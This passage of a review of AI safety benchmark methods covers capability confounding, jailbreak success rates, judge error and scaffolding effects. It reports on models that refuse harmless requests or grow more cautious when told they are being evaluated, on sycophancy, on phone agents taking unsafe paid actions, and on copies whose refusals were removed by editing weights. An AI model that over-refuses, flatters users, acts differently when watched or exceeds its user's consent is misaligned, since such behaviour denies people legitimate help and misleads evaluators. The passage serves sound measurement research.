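Here c is the stated confidence and p(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part measures misplaced confidence. The second part is small when the model is nearly always right, so accurate models get good Brier scores even if their confidence is somewhat off. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for the square root of the first part alone. Dropping the second part removes most of the influence of capability without any statistical adjustment.

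A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability. A developer with a large budget may both train a more capable model and spend more on safety, in which case even a perfect safety test would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations between many safety scores and the computing power used in training, but these could have the same explanation, since the same budget pays for computing power and safety work.

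Later studies found weaker links between capability and safety on other kinds of tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models choose dangerous tools when they have safe alternatives, and reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment across 21 models, but only −0.16 after adding 19 newer ones. Because this correlation changes so much with the sample, it is a poor basis for adjusting the scores of models outside the sample.

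*Safety, or Just Capability?* also compared organisations after adjusting their models' safety ranks for capability. Differences between organisations remained, with effect sizes of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks. On this scale, 0 means that a model's organisation doesn't help predict its adjusted rank, and 1 means that it predicts the rank perfectly. The differences persisted when the researchers left out any one organisation. This is some of the best evidence that model families differ in safety for reasons other than capability. But the study measured capability by scores on two question-answering tests, MMLU and GPQA, which may miss the skills an agent needs. The result also doesn't identify which of an organisation's choices caused the differences.

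### Refusing, telling the truth and judging context

Adjusting for capability would be simpler if safety were one trait. The analysis of 192 models by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows why a single safety score is hard to adjust. They modelled the chance that a model gives the answer a benchmark counts as correct as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the difficulty of the prompt, a is how sharply the prompt separates models, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They estimated θ for every model on each of eight safety benchmarks, and then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

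Refusal strictness is the clearest factor. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both count refusals of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Each had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which counts answers to harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. An average of the eight benchmarks would count refusals several times, and a developer could raise it by making a model refuse more of everything. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), this is partly why some researchers now count helpfulness as part of a safe answer, such as when a model explains why it can't do what the user asks.

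The truthfulness factor was nearly uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while the factor for context-dependent harm had a correlation of 0.65 with it. None of the eight benchmarks measures general capability, so we can't tell from this analysis how much each factor reflects capability. Truthfulness seems most likely to reflect it, because TruthfulQA helps define that factor and had a correlation of 0.81 with capability in *Safetywashing*. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together, and that their data don't clearly establish whether there are two factors or three.

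Refusal strictness, at least, can change a great deal while capability stays the same. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged but told the models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. θ on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, which would raise a model's refusal rate from 50% to 84% on a prompt with a = 1.

### Agents that are too weak to do harm

A phone-use agent operates a smartphone for its user by tapping and typing. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 moments from the use of more than 130 Chinese apps in which the agent's next action could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent may also tap somewhere irrelevant, which avoids the payment only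 because the agent failed to do anything useful.

The researchers tested eight agents and could score 684 of the moments automatically. These are the results for five of the agents, with their success rates on ordinary phone tasks for comparison.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
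| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM was the second safest of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini, when judged only by unsafe actions. It avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of the moments but took the safe one in only 19.0%. Claude and MobileAgent did equally well on ordinary tasks, yet MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often as Claude, so the difference is hard to attribute to capability.

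Across the eight agents, success on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with the safe share of those actions. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. The second correlation is very uncertain, because with eight agents its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.56 to 0.81.

An experiment gives better evidence that inability can look like safety. The researchers removed the screenshot, so five models had only the instruction and the history of earlier actions. On average, the share of moments in which a model did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell by about two thirds, from 13.0% to 4.1%. The safe share of relevant actions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the models, stayed at about 80%, so the drop in unsafe actions did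 not come from better choices.

The safe share of relevant actions is an imperfect way to adjust for ability because it compares different moments for different agents. AutoGLM's 66.7% is an example. When the user's instruction was itself harmful, AutoGLM chose safely in only 33% of the cases where it took a relevant action, against 91% for Gemini. In all other situations, it chose safely in 99% of such cases, against 83% for Gemini. But AutoGLM took a relevant action in only 100 of those 492 other situations, and they may have been the easy ones.

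"Nothing useful" is also an imperfect measure of inability. It includes some sensible actions that the researchers hadn't listed as safe, such as asking the user for help. Counting 98 of these as safe didn't change the ranking by safe actions, however. The category depends on instructions too. When a new prompt allowed agents to go ahead without asking as often, Claude's rate rose from 38.0% to 51.5% with the same model and screens.

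### Deciding whether to adjust

Whether to adjust for capability depends on which effect we want to estimate. If a developer with a large budget trains more capable models and also happens to use a certain safety method, capability is correlated with the method but not caused by it. Capability also affects the test scores, so it is a confounder. To estimate the method's effect, we should compare models of equal capability.

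Other safety methods work by changing what a model can do. A developer might remove texts on virology from the training data so that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen. The model's knowledge of virology is then a mediator. If we compared this model only with others that know equally little, we would adjust away the benefit of the method.

Someone who wants to know how much harm a product will do in use shouldn't adjust for capability. A harmful task that an agent fails to complete does no damage, whether the agent failed because of safety training or its developer's small budget.

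In the following invented example, testers give the same harmful tasks to agents from two families.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts the task | 20% | 50% |
| Attempt succeeds | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful tasks completed | 16% | 10% |
| Harmful tasks completed if half of all attempts succeeded | 10% | 25% |

Family B is the safer product, since it completes 10% of the harmful tasks and A completes 16%. When we compare safety methods, we should adjust for success rates if B's attempts fail only because its developer had less computing power. A is then safer at any success rate we assign to both families. But if B's attempts fail because its developer deliberately removed dangerous knowledge, the low success rate is a result of B's safety method, so we should use the unadjusted figures, and B is safer.

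Real cases are likely to be mixed. Suppose that B's method lowers its success rate from 80% to 40%, and its smaller budget lowers it further to 20%. We would want to adjust for the budget but not for the method. With A's budget, B would succeed in 40% of its attempts and complete 20% of the tasks, more than A. A general capability score can't separate the two causes because it measures only their combined effect.

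These calculations assume that an agent would attempt the same share of harmful tasks if it became more capable. This may be wrong, since a more capable agent might recognise more of the tasks as harmful. If the assumption holds and B's weakness comes from its budget, B's advantage won't last. A later model whose attempts succeed 80% of the time would complete 40% of the harmful tasks.

### Giving every model the same training

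Researchers can also modify the models to make them more alike before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this for capability tests in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers differ in how much they train their models on tasks that resemble a test, such as multiple-choice questions, and this gives some models an advantage. It isn't cheating, because the models needn't have seen the actual test questions.

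The study covered 56 base models, which are models that have learned from large amounts of text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers described the accuracy A of each model by

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which a model only guesses, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of mathematics.

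Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was also clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, and Pythia's models did no better than guessing. After it, none of the three model families was better than the others for the computing power it had used.

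To check the method, the researchers created an advantage themselves by training only some copies of the older models on the practice material. Those copies led the others by 9 and 22 points, similar to the newer models' leads. Training both groups further on the same material reduced the leads to less than one point, which shows that the method can undo an advantage whose cause is known.

Equal training could help compare safety on tests that reward practice at a format, such as multiple-choice questions about ethics. But if the test counts refusals, training all the models to refuse would overwrite the developers' safety training, which is what we want to compare. The results would then show how well each model responds to the new training. The method also requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most closed models, and it doesn't test any filters around the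 product. Even after equal training, models still differ in size, architecture and the rest of their training data, though the formula accounts for computing power.

### Comparing a model with its untrained counterpart

Another approach compares a model with a copy of itself that has had its safety training removed. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) did this for four open models. To make such a copy, engineers find the pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, then change the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. The copy seldom refuses but keeps most of the model's abilities. On ordinary tasks in several languages, the average score of the Llama 3.3 copy was 0.4 points lower than the original's, and that of the Gemma 3 copy was 3.8 points lower.

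We can use the pairs to examine how much safety training changed each model. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe replies to English jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Original | Altered copy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 30.5% | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.7% | 66.0% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 83.8% | 78.4 |

The originals are almost equally safe, but the differences between them and their altered copies range from 22.5 to 78.4 points. Gemma's safety training may have improved safety more than Llama's did. Llama may also have been safer before safety training, perhaps because of its other training data, or the alteration may have removed less of its safety training. Comparing the pairs doesn't show which explanation is correct. It also doesn't measure the benefit of a developer filtering harmful texts out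 of the training data, since the filtering makes both the original and the copy safer.

Yoon and colleagues mainly wanted to know what safety training costs users in different languages. They gave both members of each pair harmless requests that look risky, such as how to kill a Python process, and had an AI judge choose the more helpful reply. They define the cost in language L as the probability that the altered copy wins:

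Cost(L) = P(altered copy preferred to original | L).

Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the loss from safety training was 19.3 percentage points larger than in English for Gemma 3, 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 points larger for Llama 3.3. For Qwen3 it was 10.3 points smaller, which the researchers attribute to safety training having less effect outside English. A ranking of model families by this loss in English may therefore not hold in Thai.

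The loss of helpfulness from safety training is harder to interpret than the gap between languages. In English, Gemma's altered copy won only about 18% of the time, which taken literally would mean that safety training made Gemma more helpful. More likely, the alteration damaged the copy in other ways. On ordinary requests that don't look risky, Gemma's gap between languages shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the gap seems to come from how the models handle sensitive topics.

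For a cleaner comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen3 base model themselves. Both versions learned from the same 60,000 instruction examples in several languages, plus another 20,000 ordinary examples for one version and 20,000 English safety training examples for the other. The loss from safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The gap for the altered copy of the larger Qwen3 was in the same direction.

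In this last experiment, the two versions had the same base model and differed only in those 20,000 examples, so capability couldn't have confounded the comparison. But the safety examples came from a published recipe for a different model, OLMo 3, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the Qwen developer's own safety training. To find out whether one developer's safety training works better than another's, researchers would have to apply both to the same base models, but developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to do this.

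## Experiments that separate the model from the test

Outside researchers can seldom change how a developer trains a model, but they can run the same models through several versions of a test. This can show how much a gap in safety scores depends on the questions, the number of attempts or the judge.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Comparisons of how well models resist jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate. This is the share of harmful goals, such as obtaining a phishing email, for which a judge decides that an attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing such rates. The estimands must be comparable, so both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. The measurements must also be valid, so each rate must reflect the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

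The estimand here has three parts: a definition of a harmful reply, a population of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. Changing one of these between two models is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

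1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded for 89% of goals and a rival attack for 31%. But they generated 392 replies per goal for their own attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival attack got a single reply. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Their attack may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two rates.

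Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves without a jailbreak. They sent 160 harmful prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using settings that made the replies more varied. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but sophisticated jailbreaks may owe much of their apparent success to the number of attempts.

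Allowing more attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, model A gives a harmful reply on 5% of attempts at any harmful prompt. Model B always complies with one tenth of the harmful prompts and never with the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one attempt per prompt | 5% | 10% |
| Success rate with 50 attempts per prompt | 92% | 10% |

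Model A is safer if people ask once, but model B is much safer if they keep trying. Two careful studies could therefore rank the models in opposite orders and both be correct about what they measured.

Even with the same number of attempts, a success rate means little if the prompts aren't harmful. The set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked its ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

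### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose that a share α of a model's replies is truly harmful. A judge flags some of these correctly, and this share is its true positive rate, or TPR. It also flags some of the harmless replies by mistake, and this share is its false positive rate, or FPR. Harmful replies contribute TPR × α to the measured rate and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − α), so

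expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe models look different.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful replies (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

For model A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model B looks 14 points worse, although the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The judge's mistakes about A are mostly missed harms, and its mistakes about B are mostly false alarms. Reporting the judge's accuracy, even separately for each model, wouldn't reveal this differential judge error.

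Judge error rates that are the same for both models distort the comparison less. The expected measured gap is then (TPR − FPR) times the true gap, so a judge with a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23% would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6. As long as the judge is more likely to flag a harmful reply than a harmless one, it can't create or reverse a gap, apart from random variation.

Testers who know the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

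α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both models in the table. But testers need separate error rates for each model, which they can estimate by having people label a sample of its replies. If they used the average error rates of 83% and 23% for both models, the "corrected" rates would be 38% for A and 62% for B, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model, which jailbreaking studies rarely do.

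They also cite evidence that the problem is real. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified a characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If each judge's errors had been the same for both models, the judges would have agreed on which was safer, so at least one probably made different errors on the two models, unless the judges defined harm differently.

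Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random and scores all 392 replies to a prompt, it will find at least one "success" about 98% of the time, even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

A published benchmark usually comes with a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. When two benchmarks give different results for the same model, either the prompts or the scorer could be the cause. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two with a crossed design, combining every prompt set with every scorer from five benchmarks. The harm categories in all five come from the usage policies of major AI providers.

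The experiment used 13 open models: four standard assistants, three altered to seldom refuse, and six that other people had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same reply, so any disagreement between scorers about a prompt set came from the scorers.

The table shows how large the disagreement can be on one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions. It gives the share of replies to ForbiddenQuestions prompts that each benchmark's scorer counted as unsafe.

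| Scorer | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's requires an answer to contain specific harmful details. One model could therefore score 97% unsafe in one report and another model 12% unsafe in a second report, even if the two models behave identically.

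Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. However, scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive.

The two factors also interact. Scorers disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's prompts, which were selected partly for toxic wording. They disagreed less about replies to StrongREJECT's prompts, where a model either gives the specific information requested or doesn't. Many of the disputed replies explained something sensitive, such as how a data breach can expose private information, without giving instructions. In others, the model refused and then explained the subject anyway.

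The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of the rankings because it gave nearly every model the same score. They ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each remaining combination. Google's Gemma 2 always placed between 11 and 13, and two of the three altered models always placed between 1 and 4. Ranks in the middle were much less stable: one finance model's rank varied over nine positions, and the ranks of another finance model and a medical model each varied over six. A bank choosing between two finance models could therefore find that two reputable benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

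Khan and Hadfield-Menell also borrowed a test from psychology to check whether benchmarks measure the kinds of harm they name. If "privacy" means the same thing on two benchmarks, their privacy rankings should agree more than either agrees with, say, the fraud ranking on the same benchmark.

| Category | Correlation for the same harm on different benchmarks | Correlation with other harms on the same benchmark |
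|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of ten categories passed, and three of those passed by less than 0.01, a margin far too small to be meaningful with 13 models. The failures are more informative, because a claim that one model protects privacy better than another may depend mostly on whose privacy questions and scorer the testers used.

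### Rewording the judge's instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell couldn't tell whether the judge model or its instructions made the difference, because a scorer combines several choices. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model constant and changed only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that all contained the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they told the judge to check a reply claim by claim or give one overall verdict, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

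| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from wording rather than from the two planned differences. With claim-by-claim checking and an expert role, DeepSeek's rate was 13.3% when the prompt introduced the judge as an expert in AI safety assessment and 33.3% when it introduced the judge as a seasoned content safety specialist. Without human labels, Zhang can't say which rate is closer to the truth.

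The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with less than 6 points in every other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate across the six models varied by about 12 points. A test without copyright requests would probably have been much less sensitive to wording.

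The models' ranking varied less than their rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, by between 5 and 15 points. A stricter prompt raised most models' rates together, so DeepSeek stayed in last place even though its rate changed by 24 points. But the stable ranking only helps when comparing models within one study. Someone who compared DeepSeek's 13.3% from a report with a lenient prompt to GLM-5's 26.6% from a report with a strict one would conclude that DeepSeek was safer, although it did worse than GLM-5 under every prompt.

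Models with similar harmful rates did change order between prompts. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests to see whether such reversals depended on the particular requests. In 84% of the samples, whether GLM-5 or Sonnet was safer depended on the prompt. Zhang also describes MiniMax's rank as the safest model as stable, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in 52% of the samples.

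A supplementary experiment with three judge models was not crossed. Each judge received different prompts, and Zhang warns that the design is partly confounded. GLM-5 judged 14.2% of replies harmful, MiniMax 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%. Sonnet looks the most lenient, but the different prompts may explain some of the gap. The main experiment contains Sonnet's results for all 12 prompts, so we can compare the judges fairly.

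| Judge | Its harmful rate | Sonnet's average rate with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

When all three judges received the same prompts, Sonnet was stricter than the other two. It had looked lenient because it had received the wordings that led to the fewest "harmful" verdicts.

### Changing the answer format and the software around a model

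The experiments so far mostly changed how researchers scored a reply. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also changed how the model produced it, by using scaffolds, which are software that organises a model's work. Gringras tested six models without a scaffold and with three different ones. The first was a loop that lets the model use simple tools. The second added a critic, a second copy of the model that criticises a draft. In the third, called "map-reduce", copies of the model answer parts of a question and another copy combines their answers.

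The test covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from an older Gemini model that a provider supplied instead of the intended one.

On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The tool loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The map-reduce result held across most ways of analysing the data. Of 384 exploratory combinations of analysis choices, 256 included map-reduce, and 249 of those pointed to lower safety.

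The next table compares the five models that have results for all four benchmarks. Its last two columns come from a smaller experiment in which the models answered the same 70 questions about sycophancy in two formats.

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | All benchmarks, map-reduce | Not sycophantic, multiple-choice | Not sycophantic, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
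| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Llama was the least safe of the five when used directly and the second safest under map-reduce. It barely improved, but the other four got worse. Opus kept first place, although its lead over the next model shrank from about 12 points to about 2.

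The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, has higher averages than all of these, at 89.6% directly and 90.4% under map-reduce, but they leave out sycophancy, on which every other model did badly. If we also remove sycophancy from Opus's averages, the published rates imply about 94% directly and 79% under map-reduce. Opus therefore did better than Gemini when used directly and worse under map-reduce, which can't be seen from the overall averages.

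For sycophancy, which model did best depended on the questions. GPT-5.2 did best on a smaller set of multiple-choice questions, and Opus did best on open-ended ones. But on the main experiment's 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus resisted sycophancy more often than GPT-5.2 when the models were used directly (49.0% against 42.5%). Under map-reduce, Opus fell to 32.2% on those 500 questions and Llama rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, but the average for all the models hardly changed.

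The effects of format and scaffold partly overlap. Under map-reduce, the copies of the model that answered parts of a question mostly didn't see the multiple-choice options. When Gringras gave them the options for 200 questions, four models regained between 40% and 91% of the safety they had lost, and Llama regained none. The new prompt also told the copies to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

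The comparison of formats has a confounder too. Open-ended answers scored higher than multiple-choice answers by 19.6 points for sycophancy, 5.7 for common misconceptions and 4.8 for social bias. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by matching them to a key, while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could therefore produce the same gaps. On a test of general knowledge, open-ended answers scored 9.2 points lower, which suggests that the judge isn't lenient about everything, but it could still be lenient about safety.

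The programs that score multiple-choice answers also make mistakes. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and a program that didn't look for its last answer scored it at 76.7% accuracy on the bias questions. Using the last answer raised this to 93.0% and hardly changed the other models' scores. In a separate comparison of commercial scaffolds, a program mistook the word "I" for an answer choice. This mostly affected the scaffold with long replies and contributed to a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which fell to 15 points after a correction.

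Gringras's figure for the format gap in social bias changed between versions of the study. It was 16.2 points in an essay about the first version, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and 4.8 in the later version. The open-ended rate was 99.2% in both versions, so the whole change came from the multiple-choice rate. The essay also describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave one model the same mathematics test and got different scores. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how long they allowed replies to be.

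Gringras estimated that an average over the four benchmarks would distinguish the models with a reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88). An interval this wide gives a buyer little reason to rely on an overall safety score, though it doesn't prove that such a score is useless.

### Comparing models without labelled data

Some organisations need to compare models in a language or field for which nobody has built a benchmark. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run on its own computers. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An auditor talks to the target model about a scenario, such as a citizen asking for legal guidance, and a judge rates the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. For N scenarios with ratings sᵢ,

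Score = (100 / 4N) × Σ sᵢ.

The tool also reports the share of critical failures, because an average can hide them. A model rated 3 in every scenario scores 75, and so does a model rated 4 in three quarters of the scenarios and 0 in the rest.

Because there are no correct answers to compare the ratings to, Gautam and colleagues propose three checks. The first is whether the tool can detect a known difference in safety. They compared models with copies altered to stop refusing, like those Yoon and colleagues used. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a run of the original had at least a 0.89 probability of scoring higher than a run of its altered copy at every model size.

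The second check is whether scores depend more on the target than on the auditor and judge. Partial η², the variance a factor explains as a share of that variance plus the unexplained remainder, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The third check is whether the scores are repeatable. For the unaltered models, a single run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

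The choice of auditor needed the most care. When the researchers added GPT-5 as an auditor, even the safe models failed so often that the differences between models nearly disappeared. A strong auditor is useful for finding weaknesses but can hide which model has more of them. Weak judges cause a different problem because they can underrate serious failures. Of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious failures, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the two larger local judges.

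The researchers then compared two families, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four matched sizes. Borealis scored higher at every size, by 0.8 points for the smallest models and by 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 for the others. At the largest size, it also had a lower critical failure rate overall (15.3% against 22.8%). But its rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's in the scenarios about language, so an agency that cared most about those scenarios might choose Gemma.

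This procedure is a sensible minimum, but the checks give only limited support to the comparison of families. All the target models in the checks were from the Qwen3.5 family, as were the auditors and judges except GPT-5, so the checks can't show whether a judge makes different errors on different families. The checks also used eight scenarios, while the comparison used 36, and Gautam and colleagues say that changing the scenarios creates a new instrument. A tool that detects when a model has lost its refusals may still miss the subtler differences between two ordinary products.

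### Which rankings survive

Large differences between models mostly remain when the scorer changes. DeepSeek V3 stayed last under all 12 of Zhang's prompts, and Gemma 2 stayed near the top in the crossed experiment by Khan and Hadfield-Menell. Models in the middle often change places, so a lead of a few points under one judge is weak evidence that a model is safer.

Changing the scaffold can alter even the ends of a ranking, as when Llama moved from last place to second. Both rankings may be right, each for its own product, because the model may really behave differently under each scaffold. A hospital that plans to run a model under map-reduce should therefore test it that way instead of averaging over configurations it won't use. Changing only the scorer is different because the replies stay the same, so at most one of two conflicting rankings can be right for a given definition of harm.

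Agreement between scorers is also weaker evidence when they share a judge model. Three of the five scorers in the crossed experiment used GPT-4o-mini. If that judge misclassifies responses in one model family's style, such as refusals followed by long explanations, all three scorers could make the same mistake and agree on a wrong ranking. Crossing reveals disagreement between judges, but testers need human labels for each model to detect errors the judges share.

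### What crossing can't fix

A crossed experiment tests every model under the same conditions, but the experimenter doesn't control how the models were trained. Gringras's six models came from six developers, and crossing them with more prompts and judges doesn't remove the other differences between them.

The experiment's 60,112 usable answers are plenty for comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 on these questions, but they can't support a claim about Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families because the experiment included only one model per developer.

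A test may suit one model better than another in every condition. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions. Excluding Opus reduced the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The remaining loss supports the finding about map-reduce, but it doesn't establish that Opus deserved its high scores. That would require a test built without Opus.

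Testing every model on five public prompt sets also wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained its model on all five, so testers would need to add prompts that no developer has seen.

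## Developers and outside evaluators

A developer profits when its model looks safe, so it seems natural to trust an outside evaluator's verdict more. The claim that outsiders judge better could mean that they are more accurate, are stricter, cover more kinds of harm, or give the public more reason to believe them. In an invented example, a developer and an outside institute review the same 100 replies, 20 of which are harmful.

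| | Developer | Outside institute |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Harmless replies flagged (of 80) | 2 | 24 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 92 | 74 |

The institute is stricter and misses four fewer harmful replies than the developer, but it raises 22 more false alarms, so the developer is right more often. The institute's verdicts are more useful only if a miss is more than five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. To find out which of them is more accurate, we need correct labels from an independent source. Comparisons of developers with outside evaluators seldom have such labels, so they mostly show who is stricter or who covers more.

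### What differs besides independence

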